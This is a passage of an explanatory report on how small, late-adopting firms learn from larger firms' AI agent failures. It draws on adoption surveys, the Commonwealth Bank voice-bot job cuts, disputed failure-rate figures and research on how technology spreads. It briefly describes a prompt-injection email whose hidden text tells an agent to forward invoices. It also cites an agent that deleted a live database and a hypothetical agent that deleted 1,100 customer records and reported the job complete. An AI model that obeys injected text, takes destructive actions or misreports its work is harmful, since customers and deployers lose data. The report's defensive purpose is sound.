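# How failure knowledge from early AI adopters reaches late adopters

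## What is failure knowledge, and who would need to receive it?

Failure knowledge is what a firm knows about how and why a technology deployment went wrong, and what would have prevented it. Large companies were among the first to use AI agents, so they have had the most time to build up this knowledge. Many of the firms now adopting agents are small, and few researchers have measured whether they learn from earlier adopters' mistakes or repeat them.

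An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases or code, with some freedom to choose its actions. For example, an agent at a heating company with nine employees might read the shared inbox, work out that a customer's boiler has lost pressure, find a gap in Thursday's calendar, book an engineer and, after the visit, send the invoice through the accounting software. A chatbot could draft the same messages, but someone in the office would read them before anything happened. The agent books and bills by itself, so its mistakes result in missed appointments and wrong invoices.

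The company that sells the agent and the company that sells the AI model inside it are both vendors. The heating company is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Vendors and deployers see different parts of a failure. The vendor may be able to see how the same product behaves for thousands of customers, but only the deployer knows that nobody was home on Thursday.

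An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or was implicated in it. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent drafts a bill for £18,000 instead of £180, and the bookkeeper happens to catch it. People who collect reports of such events disagree about whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection founded to help developers avoid repeating bad outcomes, includes near harms as well as cases as serious as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act cover only harm that has occurred. It also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk fields collect them routinely. Late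 adopters lose out as a result, because they could learn the same lesson from the £18,000 bill whether or not the bookkeeper caught it.

Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of the same model is one incident or many. The distinction matters because if a thousand heating companies rent the same agent, a database could record a single flaw in it as one entry or as a thousand.

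### Early and late adopters

An early adopter starts using a technology before most similar firms do, and a late adopter starts after them. The most detailed recent figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six rounds up to 4 October 2026.

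| Employees | US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Comparisons over time need care because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", which gave much lower numbers. Since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead.

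AI use also rises with firm size in other countries. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used AI, against 49% of those with 250 or more. In the EU, about 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to the Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* gives Eurostat rates for 2024 of 41% for large firms, 21% for medium-sized ones and 11% for small ones.

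Large firms are more likely to use AI, but most firms that use it are small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, puts firms with 250 or more employees at 0.9% of all US firms, though they employ 56% of the workers. At the October adoption rates, this means that fewer than two in every hundred AI-using firms are large. The rest have fewer than 250 employees, the definition of "small firm" used here. Roughly three in four small firms did not report using AI, so any lesson meant for them would have to reach a very large number of separate firms.

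"Using AI" also includes very light use, so a three-person bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank with agents in its back office. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same Census survey, reports that 57% of AI-using firms use it in three business functions or fewer, and that the most common task for generative AI is writing or editing. Agents are much less common. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey from 2025, 16% of businesses used some AI and only 7% of those used agents, so about one business in ninety used agents. That figure is surely too low by now, but it means that most firms of every size were, until recently, late adopters of agents.

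Smaller firms do not always adopt later, either. In the table above, firms with one to four employees use AI more than those with five to nineteen, a pattern Bonney and colleagues call J-shaped. Only about a tenth of the businesses in their sample responded, so a gap of a percentage point or two deserves little weight on its own. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) had already noted relatively high use among very small businesses in 2023 and 2024.

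Age probably explains some of it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found more AI use at younger firms, which also tend to be small. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* tracks payments for AI services. Among small firms that started in 2025, one in ten had paid for AI within six months, whereas those that started in 2019 took more than six years to reach that share. Industry matters too. In the spring of 2026, about 14% of US retailers used AI, compared with almost 40% of firms in the information sector (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so a fairly big chain of shops can easily adopt AI later than a two-person design studio.

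Lateness and smallness affect learning in opposite ways. A firm that adopts late can learn from failures that have already happened, but a small firm has fewer people who could read about them and act. A two-person studio that hands its accounts to an AI agent in its first month runs into the failures early and has nobody to investigate them. The typical late adopter, an established business of five or fifteen people, can at least learn from earlier failures if the lessons reach it.

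### Three kinds of failure

People who talk about AI "failing" in business can mean quite different things.

The most common complaint is that a project yields no value. The heating company pays for its agent for half a year, the staff go on booking visits by hand, and the owner cancels. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had so far had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm. Not all of those firms had failed at anything (the executives who used AI themselves did so for about an hour and a half a week), but the survey suggests that AI often changes little.

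In an accident, the agent does harm that nobody intended, often while acting within its permissions. For example, it double-books every engineer for a week in January, or it quotes an old price to two hundred customers.

Another kind of failure is a security weakness that someone exploits. The best-known one for agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. For example, a stranger emails the heating company about a leak and includes, in white letters on a white background at the foot of the message, a request to forward the last fifty invoices to an outside address. The model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. If it follows the request, the attacker gets the invoices without breaking a password.

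Safety lessons come mainly from accidents and exploited weaknesses. A disappointing project costs the firm its own money, while a deleted booking or a leaked invoice hurts customers who never agreed to the experiment. Advice such as "pick a task that matters to the business" helps firms avoid disappointing projects but doesn't help them stop an attacker. Firms nonetheless tend to discuss disappointing projects, accidents and exploited weaknesses together, as "lessons from our AI rollout". As a result, people treat figures on how many AI projects disappoint as a measure of how often AI does harm, which they are not. A firm can also pass on many lessons about budgets and staff training but none about safety.

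Accidents and attacks are less distinct than they seem, at least for the deployer. An agent that can send any file to any address may do so because it misread a request or because an intruder told it to. Limiting that permission helps in both cases.

### Six steps from one firm to another

Six things have to happen for a safety lesson to pass from one firm to another. People must notice the failure, find its cause, and write an account of it. The firm must then release the account, the account must reach another firm, and that firm must change what it does.

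In a hypothetical case, a mail-order company with 3,000 employees uses an AI agent to remove duplicates from its customer database and gives it permission to delete records. Over a weekend, the agent deletes 1,100 records that were not duplicates. Most belonged to parents and children who share a name and an address.

When an agent wrongly deletes a customer's account, no alarm goes off. The agent had permission to delete, the database raises no error, and the agent reports the job complete. The company finds out only if the customer calls about a missing order and a clerk asks why the account is gone, which needs to happen before the last good backup expires. Automated monitoring catches only some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those services were professionally run,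 and a firm with no monitoring staff can hardly expect to do better.

Failure knowledge also includes the cause. "The AI got it wrong" is true but too vague to learn from. A useful explanation would be that the agent matched on name and address but not on date of birth, that it could delete without a person's approval, and that the team had tested it on a sample with no families in it. To find this out, an investigator needs one record of what the agent did and what permissions it held, and another of who approved the arrangement and with what safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues call for both, and they warn that the memory systems in present agents may not support this kind of tracing. If the company deletes its logs after two weeks, it may never learn the cause in this much detail.

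Suppose the engineer on duty does work it out. She removes the delete permission in five minutes and closes the ticket with the note "restored from backup, perms fixed". Her colleagues understand the note, but an outsider would not, and the company will lose that knowledge once she changes jobs.

Or she writes a careful two-page account, and the legal department sees a signed admission that the company lost customer data and files it away. If the backup had restored everything by Monday noon, the company may even conclude that no harm occurred and that, under a definition like the OECD's, there was no incident to report.

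Suppose the company publishes its account anyway, on its engineering blog. The manager of a letting agency with twelve staff could use it, because she is about to connect an AI agent to her list of tenants, but she doesn't read engineering blogs. Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI* reports that when British small businesses want advice on technology, 64% turn to their accountant, 56% search online and 22% would turn to the government. These figures cover advice in general, not warnings about failures, but they suggest that the story of the 1,100 records would have to reach her through an accountant or an online search. She is unlikely to search for it if she doesn't know the risk exists.

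Even if she reads it, it looks like somebody else's problem, because she has 300 tenants rather than two million customers. To act on it, she has to see the resemblance to her own situation, find the permission settings, and have a product that offers something between full access and none. She needs know-how, the practical knowledge of making a technology work in her particular firm. This is harder to pass on than signalling, the news that the technology exists and what she could gain from it.

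Losses compound over the six steps. If four in five lessons survived each step, about a quarter would survive all six, and if only half survived each step, one in 64 would. These rates are made up, and in practice some failures are more likely to be passed on than others. Many people notice a spectacular failure, and newspapers report it with or without the firm's consent. A dull one, such as a clumsy merge of customer records, is passed on only if someone is diligent at every step, and dull failures are probably the kind a letting agency is most likely to meet.

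If the vendor hears about the deletions, it can change the product so that the agent needs a person's approval before deleting anything in bulk. This protects the letting agency, but its manager never learns that anything went wrong elsewhere, so she won't know to look for that setting when she switches to a cheaper product next year.

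## What do companies learn when their AI agents fail?

Large companies have mostly described their experience with AI agents in voluntary interviews and vendor case studies. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, is an exception because its staff and their union exposed a mistake the bank had presented as an efficiency gain.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, the bank put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist if necessary, as iTnews reported in *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It was at the simple end of what counts as an AI agent. In late July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

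The people answering the phones disagreed, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and sending team leaders to take calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It let the 45 workers choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment, and it promised to review its internal processes. One of them, Kathryn Sullivan, confronted the bank's leaders at its annual meeting in October, saying that some of the jobs on offer were not the ones people had lost. The chairman replied, "We made a mistake," as Rose reported in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*.

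The bank's explanation is too vague to help other companies avoid the same mistake. In a statement reported in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, it blamed an assessment that "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union was more helpful, saying managers had admitted they did not properly consider that a rise in calls would go on for months.

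The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week may also have been too small to measure reliably. Microsoft, which began building a customer service system with the bank in early 2024, says the contact centre receives 50,000 phone calls a day. If that figure covers the same lines, the saving is less than 1% of the total, and normal monthly variation could hide a change that small or be mistaken for one. The bot may have sent every caller to the right place, and as far as outsiders can tell, the failure was that the bank based a decision about 45 people's jobs on a few weeks of call figures.

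Later accounts lost some of the detail of this lesson. ITPro misidentified the voice bot as Bumblebee, a chatbot that Sullivan had spent years preparing for the bank's written messaging service. Even the union later wrote that a chatbot had supposedly reduced the calls. A manager who read only those accounts would probably look for the fault in the chatbot's answers, but the better-documented fault was in the bank's calculations.

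The bank continued to automate customer service. The system it built with Microsoft handles more than two million conversations a month, according to Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. Microsoft reports that about 84.6% of self-service message conversations in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel, though it doesn't explain how the bank counts customers who give up. Fraud disputes follow a fixed path, and the system hands a conversation to a person if the customer's language suggests vulnerability. The executive behind the project runs Customer Service Direct, the division where the 45 worked, but Microsoft's account doesn't mention them, so another company could copy the design from it without learning about the earlier mistake.

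Commonwealth Bank also kept cutting jobs, more than 1,000 in 2026 by the union's count (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The bank attributes the latest round to structural and operational changes and says more than 500 of the people affected this year have moved into other roles. It has also started a $90 million programme to train staff to work with AI. None of this shows whether the bank now checks its call figures differently.

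A similar warning was already public when the bank announced the 45 cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that AI was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents. ITPro reports that earlier in 2025, Klarna's chief executive said the company would hire more people after all. It isn't known whether Commonwealth Bank considered Klarna's experience. In *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, the union predicts that another employer will make the same mistake even after the bank's case.

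### Which lessons hold for a firm of ten?

Other large companies have reported lessons about measurement. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, interviewed four that had scored well for their use of agents in a Fortune survey. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting its agents, then realised it learned little from the count and looked instead at how whole business processes ran. Salesforce, which sells agents as well as using them, went from hundreds of agents to a few. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of agents. Adobe, which also builds agents into its products, looked at more than whether its help desk agents closed requests faster.

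A firm of ten people is unlikely to have hundreds of agents to cut, but it does need to know whether its one agent is useful. This is harder to judge from a small number of cases. Suppose the heating company in the earlier example takes forty bookings a week and its agent gets one in a hundred wrong. That is one bad booking every two and a half weeks on average, so a two-week trial could easily have none. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan can learn faster. It sets targets for each process it gives to agents, and in six months its agents processed about $500 million of invoices for a single product line.

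The bank's lesson about staffing matters more for a small firm. Commonwealth Bank had 37,000 employees in Australia and could put team leaders on the phones when calls rose. A heating company that lays off its only receptionist has no one to put on the phones, and she may have another job by the time the owner wants her back.

The division of labour around agents is harder to copy. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026), a review of agents at banks, manufacturers and other organisations mostly outside the technology industry, describes how the taxi-app company Lyft divides the work. Customer support experts write the instructions for agents that handle simple problems, engineers review those instructions before the agents go live, and data scientists test the results. This safeguard depends on having several kinds of specialist. In a small firm, one person might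 do all three jobs, with nobody checking the work. Such a firm can still build agents. At Grand Isle Shipyard, an operations executive with no IT background built about twenty for safety and compliance.

Lessons about permissions transfer better. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate the simulations used to plan the electrical grid, and engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis. Lyft sends fraud and safety issues to a person but does not script every step its agents take, because a rigidly scripted agent can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lorica therefore distinguishes between limiting an agent's authority and limiting how it reasons.

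A firm of ten can apply the same idea by letting an agent draft invoices while a person sends them, since a draft is easier to undo than an invoice the customer has received. The firm saves less time than it hoped, and it depends on its vendor to offer the setting. Larger companies can build their own controls. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie and the Brazilian bank Itaú have each built a shared platform for this purpose, and Itaú's governs which models staff can use, what they spend and which policies apply. At another company, MRH Trowe, about 400 employees gained access to such a platform in its first month of full use, at a reported cost of roughly $14 each. A firm of ten could afford the equivalent $140, but the work of building the platform would serve far fewer people.

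Companies of any size can have trouble with their data, though the amount of work needed to fix it varies enormously. Tottenham Hotspur, the football club, spent about two years merging customer records and replacing scattered systems before it launched an agent for fans. The Dutch retailer HEMA relied on a catalogue of its teams and software that it had worked on for years. A letting agency with 300 tenants might check its tenant list in a day or two. But if its accounting and booking programs don't exchange data, it can't assign a team of engineers to connect them.

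Human review is hard to keep up. Martin (2026) reported in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* that research by MIT and Commonwealth Bank supports "beneficial friction", deliberate pauses that keep staff from relying too heavily on AI. In a firm of ten, the reviewer is often the owner, who is busy and will soon approve everything without reading it. One pause before a large payment or a bulk deletion would probably help such a firm more than a rule that someone must check every message.

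Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. They also mainly describe deployments that worked. An outsider can see that Duke Energy's engineers make the final decisions, but not whether the company adopted that rule after an agent's mistake or had it from the start. The conclusions Lazzaro's four companies share are about solving a specific business problem, getting technical and business staff to work together, and watching the return on investment. These all concern disappointing projects rather than accidents or attacks.

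### Why some lessons expire

Some lessons go out of date before most small firms hear them. In June 2025, Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research and advisory company Gartner, said that current models lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals on their own or to follow nuanced instructions over time, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. Fifteen months later, Freeport-McMoRan described invoices whose prices vary with the by-products in each load of material, and its agents had already been processing them for half a year. An owner who had concluded from Verma's assessment that agents should stick to short, uniform jobs, and who still believed it, would be turning down help that now exists.

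In August 2026 Lorica advised companies to fix their internal knowledge before paying for a bigger model. By November he had qualified this advice, adding that AI could increasingly do the fixing. The company Lovelace, for example, reports shortening some data preparation projects from months to days. Lorica's advice still applies because the records still need to match, but a firm that put off using agents because this work took Tottenham two years should estimate again how long it would take.

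Lessons about access rights, backups and responsibility last longer because they don't depend on how good the model is. When an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, part of the lesson concerned the agent's behaviour, which a later model might improve. The rest concerned what the agent could reach and whether there was a backup it couldn't reach. An intruder or a tired employee with the same access could do the same damage. The lesson from Commonwealth Bank's mistake will also last, because even if its voice bot had been flawless, someone would still have needed to check the call figures before dismissing 45 people.

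The advice can be sorted by whether it would still matter if the next model made no mistakes of its own. Special wording to keep the agent on track, or a ban on long tasks, would become unnecessary. The firm would still need to limit the agent's permissions, because someone could give the agent a wrong order. Human review falls in between. A better model needs less checking, but someone still has to answer to the customer, and people probably check less carefully when errors become rare.

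Accounts of failures tend to mix lessons about a particular model with lessons that still apply after the model is replaced. A small firm that reads in 2027 about the Replit deletion could reasonably decide that the model involved is out of date, and then fail to back up its own data.

### The 95% and 40% figures

Late adopters are more likely to have heard a failure rate than any of these lessons. The best-known rate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents. NANDA wrote that only 5% of integrated AI pilots were extracting millions in value and that the vast majority had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact", as quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025).

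*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) questions the evidence for the 95% figure. NANDA mentions 52 interviews and hundreds of data points but discloses little about who took part or how it collected the data. The closest thing to a source for the figure is a chart that puts the share of companies that have successfully implemented a custom or task-specific AI tool at 5%. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out that NANDA counted a tool as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool counted as unsuccessful might still have covered its cost. Werbach called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

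The chart may not support a 95% failure rate for pilots. It shows 20% of companies piloting a task-specific tool and 5% implementing one. If both are shares of all the companies, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The chart also shows that 80% of companies had investigated general-purpose chatbots and similar tools, and half as many, 40%, had implemented them. But as Raynovich complains, NANDA doesn't explain what each percentage is a share of, so these readings are guesses.

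Raynovich also suspects that NANDA had an interest in the result, since it promotes its own approach to agents. His counter-evidence, more than 130 published case studies in which companies report gains from AI, is weaker than his criticism. He concedes that a collection of successes is biased. The case studies can show that some projects work, but not how many fail.

What the 95% figure was said to measure changed as it spread. Virtualization Review gave it as the share of organisations that saw no return, while the headline of Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) applied it to pilots. By October, Schnitger (2025), writing for engineers, was describing it as the share of in-house tools that never get past the pilot stage. Fortune's article also noted that investors had taken the MIT report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which went beyond the report's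 findings.

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its announcement, reprinted in Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled*, cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. They were not a random sample of businesses, and the poll could not have counted cancellations that had not yet happened. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic" AI were genuine, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). Some of the cancelled projects may therefore never have involved an agent.

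It is too early to judge the forecast, which has more than a year left to run. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%. The two forecasts are compatible because a company can cancel an agent it was building and then receive one in an update to its accounting software. Many small firms are likely to get their agents through such updates.

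Cancellation is a poor measure of failure. If Salesforce dropped projects when it went from hundreds of agents to a few, Gartner's method would count each one as a failure, although Salesforce regards the change as an improvement. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts but did not announce that it was withdrawing the voice bot, so its mistake would not count. Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached wide use. This is weak support for NANDA, because a proof of concept is a test, and a company that tries many ideas expects to drop most of them.

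Suppose the manager of the letting agency hears that 95% of AI projects fail. She could wait a year or go ahead with low expectations, but the figure gives her no reason to check whether her agent can delete tenants' records. She would get more from the advice the Law Gazette passed on from the same NANDA report, to choose narrow, high-value uses that fit into existing work. The report also quotes a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to her company's $50,000 contract analysis tool. Knowing this might at least save a small firm some money.

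Even a perfectly measured failure rate would not be enough for the manager to decide about the permission setting. The manager would need to know how often firms lost records when their agents could delete without approval, compared with firms whose agents could not, and neither figure includes that comparison. NANDA's 5% also refers to custom or task-specific tools, which are mostly different from the ready-made product that a letting agency would buy.

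## How have small firms acquired know-how about a new technology?

When large companies began using computers in the 1950s, small firms lacked the know-how to run them. Many paid another company to do their computing for years before they ran a machine of their own. The manager of the letting agency is in a similar position with AI. She has heard that most AI projects fail, but she still doesn't know which settings to check.

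### Spread by news and profit

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American sociologist Everett Rogers, is the best-known account of how new things spread. People hear about an innovation, often from someone who has tried it, weigh its advantages and decide whether to adopt it. A few adventurous people go first and their acquaintances follow. The number of users grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to persuade. In this account, late adopters are mostly people who hear about the innovation late or take a lot of persuading.

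The economist Edwin Mansfield turned a similar idea into a model of firms in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961). In simplified form, if *p* is the share of firms that already use a technique, then

growth in *p* = *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

As more firms use the technique, the others have more evidence that it works, but fewer firms are left to adopt it. When 5% of firms use it, *p* × (1 − *p*) is about 0.05. At 50% it is 0.25, so adoption is about five times as fast. The number *b* is larger for a more profitable technique and smaller for one that needs a bigger investment. Mansfield compared the model with the spread of twelve innovations in four industries, including coal and steel, and it matched the data well. His data came from major firms, so it is less clear how well the model describes small ones.

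The equation has no term for knowing how to use the technique. In the equation, a firm adopts the technique once it is convinced that the technique pays. Rogers distinguished between knowing that an innovation exists and knowing how to use it, but his readers have mostly remembered what he wrote about news and persuasion.

### Why firms waited for computers

Paul Attewell, another sociologist, objected to this picture in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), a study of how American businesses took up computers. He drew the distinction between signalling, which is news about a technology, and the know-how needed to run it. Signalling spreads fast because salespeople and the trade press readily pass it on. Know-how is harder to pass on because much of it depends on a firm's own records, staff and habits, and each firm has to work that part out for itself. Attewell argued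 that firms put off buying a complex technology until they know enough to run it, or until running it takes less knowledge. A late adopter may therefore have heard about the technology years ago and be waiting for it to become easier to learn.

In 1962, only 3.4% of establishments in New York had computing in-house. About 27% got it from another part of their firm or from a service bureau, a company that processed other firms' payrolls and accounts on its own machines.

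Price must account for some of this. The IBM 1401, one of the most popular computers of the time, rented for at least $2,500 a month, which few small businesses could have justified. A bureau spreads both the price of the machine and the work of learning to run it across its customers, so the 1962 figures can't separate the two effects. Computers later became cheaper and easier to use, and firms began to bring their computing in-house. That fits Attewell's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that small firms were waiting for the price to drop.

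Shane Greenstein's work on mainframes gives Attewell some indirect support. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* compares the machines that American users had between 1968 and 1983 with the best ones available. The average machine improved as fast as the best, and was never more than six or seven years behind it. Greenstein was trying to explain why users' economic performance took so long to benefit from better computers, and found little evidence that slow replacement of old hardware was the reason. Slow learning could explain the delay, but Greenstein did not measure know-how.

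If learning is the obstacle, some firms should overcome it more easily than others. Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer tested this in *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (1997), using data from 608 organisations that could have adopted object-oriented programming, then a new way to structure software. They expected an organisation to adopt it sooner if it could spread the effort of learning over more work, already had related knowledge, and had varied technical knowledge. The data strongly confirmed all three expectations. A firm of ten people is usually at a disadvantage on each. For example, learning to audit an AI agent might take about a week whether the agent handles forty bookings a week or forty thousand, so a small firm has less work over which to spread that effort.

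### Buying the service instead of the knowledge

Attewell argues that small firms got computing through mediating institutions that emerged to supply it. These organisations, such as service bureaus and consultancies, build up know-how about a complex technology and act as intermediaries between it and the user. They can learn things that would not be worth a single customer's effort, because they use the same lesson many times.

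Bureaus also see more problems than any one customer does. If a certain payroll error occurs once in twenty years at any one firm, an owner might meet it once in her career and have no idea what it was. A bureau with 200 customers would see it about ten times a year and soon have a routine for it. Attewell called this rare event learning. It matters a great deal for safety because serious accidents are hopefully rare at any one firm.

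The bureau does not have to teach its customers any of this. It corrects the error and sends back the payroll, while the customer's clerk learns only how to fill in the time sheets. In Attewell's terms, the service is an alternative to transferring the knowledge. Consultants also provide a service, but they work inside the customer's business and may pass on some of their knowledge.

Manufacturers can also simplify the technology itself so that users need less know-how. Attewell found small firms that ran computers without a computer specialist on staff, which would have been close to impossible with the machines of 1962. But simplified technology can still leave out what a particular trade needs. One clothing maker bought generic software that could not handle returns. The developers presumably knew plenty about accounts and orders in general, but anyone in the clothing trade could have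 told them that shops routinely send garments back.

### What a firm has to know already

A firm that pays for a service may also find it harder to learn later. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, someone who has managed a database is more likely than someone who hasn't to read about the mail-order company's 1,100 deleted records and wonder what her own agent has permission to delete.

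A firm that learns little about a technology early on has less to build on when the next lesson comes, so the gap in know-how can widen by itself. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies that do research and development, and they tested the idea on American manufacturers' research spending. Applying it to a letting agency is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, since people in any trade understand a warning better when they know its subject.

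Recognising what they don't know may be the hardest part for small firms. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020) report that interviewers scored the management of Colombian firms at 2.50 out of 5 on average, while the firms' own managers scored it at 3.76. In the United States the two scores were much closer, at 3.32 and 3.57, so the worse-run firms rated themselves higher. Surveys that ask small firms what they lack in order to use AI probably share this weakness, because owners can report needs they know about, such as staff training, but not risks they have never heard of.

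### Advice that reached small firms

To test whether outside help can overcome these obstacles, researchers have offered know-how to randomly chosen firms and compared them with the rest. None of the trials below concerned AI.

In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) organised business associations in the Chinese city of Nanchang. They studied 2,820 young firms whose managers had expressed interest in joining. The firms had about 36 workers on average, according to the research centre J-PAL. Cai and Szeidl put the managers of 1,500 firms into groups of about ten and told the other 1,320 that there was no room. Each group was to meet monthly for a year. The managers usually toured one member's premises and then spent hours discussing topics such as borrowing, hiring and suppliers. By the end of the year, the meetings had raised sales by 8.1% relative to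 the firms left out, and a year after the meetings ended the effect was 10.3%.

All the firms received the same printed business information at the start, so it can't explain the difference. The 8.1% reflects more than learning, because managers also found new customers and suppliers through their groups. To isolate learning, Cai and Szeidl told randomly chosen managers about a government grant for firms and a savings opportunity for the managers themselves. Managers who had not heard about a product from the researchers were about 30 percentage points more likely to apply for it if others in their group had. News of the grant, which would strengthen a rival firm, spread less in groups where firms had more competitors. Competition did not slow news of the savings opportunity, which would not strengthen a rival. Like the grant, a warning about an AI agent could help a competitor.

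In that part of the trial, the information that spread was that a grant existed, which is signalling in Attewell's sense. The evidence on know-how is less direct. Management practice scores rose modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, in the firms that met, and firms did better when they were randomly assigned to a group with larger companies.

The Colombian trial was closer to a test of know-how. It covered 159 makers of car parts, half of them with 40 employees or fewer. Consultants assessed every firm and wrote it an improvement plan. A third of the firms then got 500 hours of individual consulting, at a cost of $28,950 each. Another third worked with the consultants in groups of three to eight firms, for 408 hours and about $10,500 per firm. The rest got no further help. The government paid. Iacovone and colleagues found that both kinds of consulting raised firms' use of good management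 practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with a level of 56% in the firms without further help. Group consulting therefore produced about the same improvement for roughly a third of the money.

The managers in a group brought photographs of the changes they had made, and if one firm was already excellent at something, the group discussed its experience in detail. In their ten-year follow-up, *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026) recall that being in a group with such a firm made no measurable difference to the others, although firms tended to improve the practices that others in their group were also improving. This casts doubt on the hope that a late adopter will pick up know-how just by talking to an early one. The groups seem to have worked because several firms tackled the same problem together, with a consultant present.

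The follow-up results for the firms in groups are striking but a little uncertain. By September 2024, 75% of the firms without consulting were still in business, and the survival rate for firms in groups was about 13 percentage points higher. Annual sales in 2021–22 were 55% higher for firms in groups, counting closed firms as having no sales. Among firms still trading, the estimated gain was 28%, but this figure is less certain. Individual consulting, which was more expensive, had no clear long-term effect. Among firms that were initially badly managed, 92% of those in groups survived, compared with 56% of those without consulting, though these percentages are based on very few firms.

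Only 36 of the 53 firms offered free group consulting completed it. Owners who dropped out mostly said they were too busy or complained of interruptions in the programme, which had started more than a year late. The researchers excluded firms with fewer than ten workers, so the trial can't show how group consulting would work for them.

### Learning from two neighbours

Pineapple farms in southern Ghana are closer to that size. Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology*, followed growers in three villages from 1996 to 1998, as farmers were switching from maize and cassava to pineapples for export. The share of farmers there who grew pineapples rose from under 10% in 1990 to over 46% in 1997. They had all heard that pineapples were profitable, but they disagreed about how much fertiliser to use.

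Conley and Udry surveyed farmers rather than running an experiment. They asked each farmer whether he had ever gone to any of seven randomly chosen people in his village for advice about his farm. The median farmer had two such contacts. The researchers then checked whether farmers changed their use of fertiliser after their contacts had surprisingly good or bad harvests. Neighbours share the same rain and pests and may change their methods together for that reason alone, so the researchers also accounted for what farmers on nearby plots were doing.

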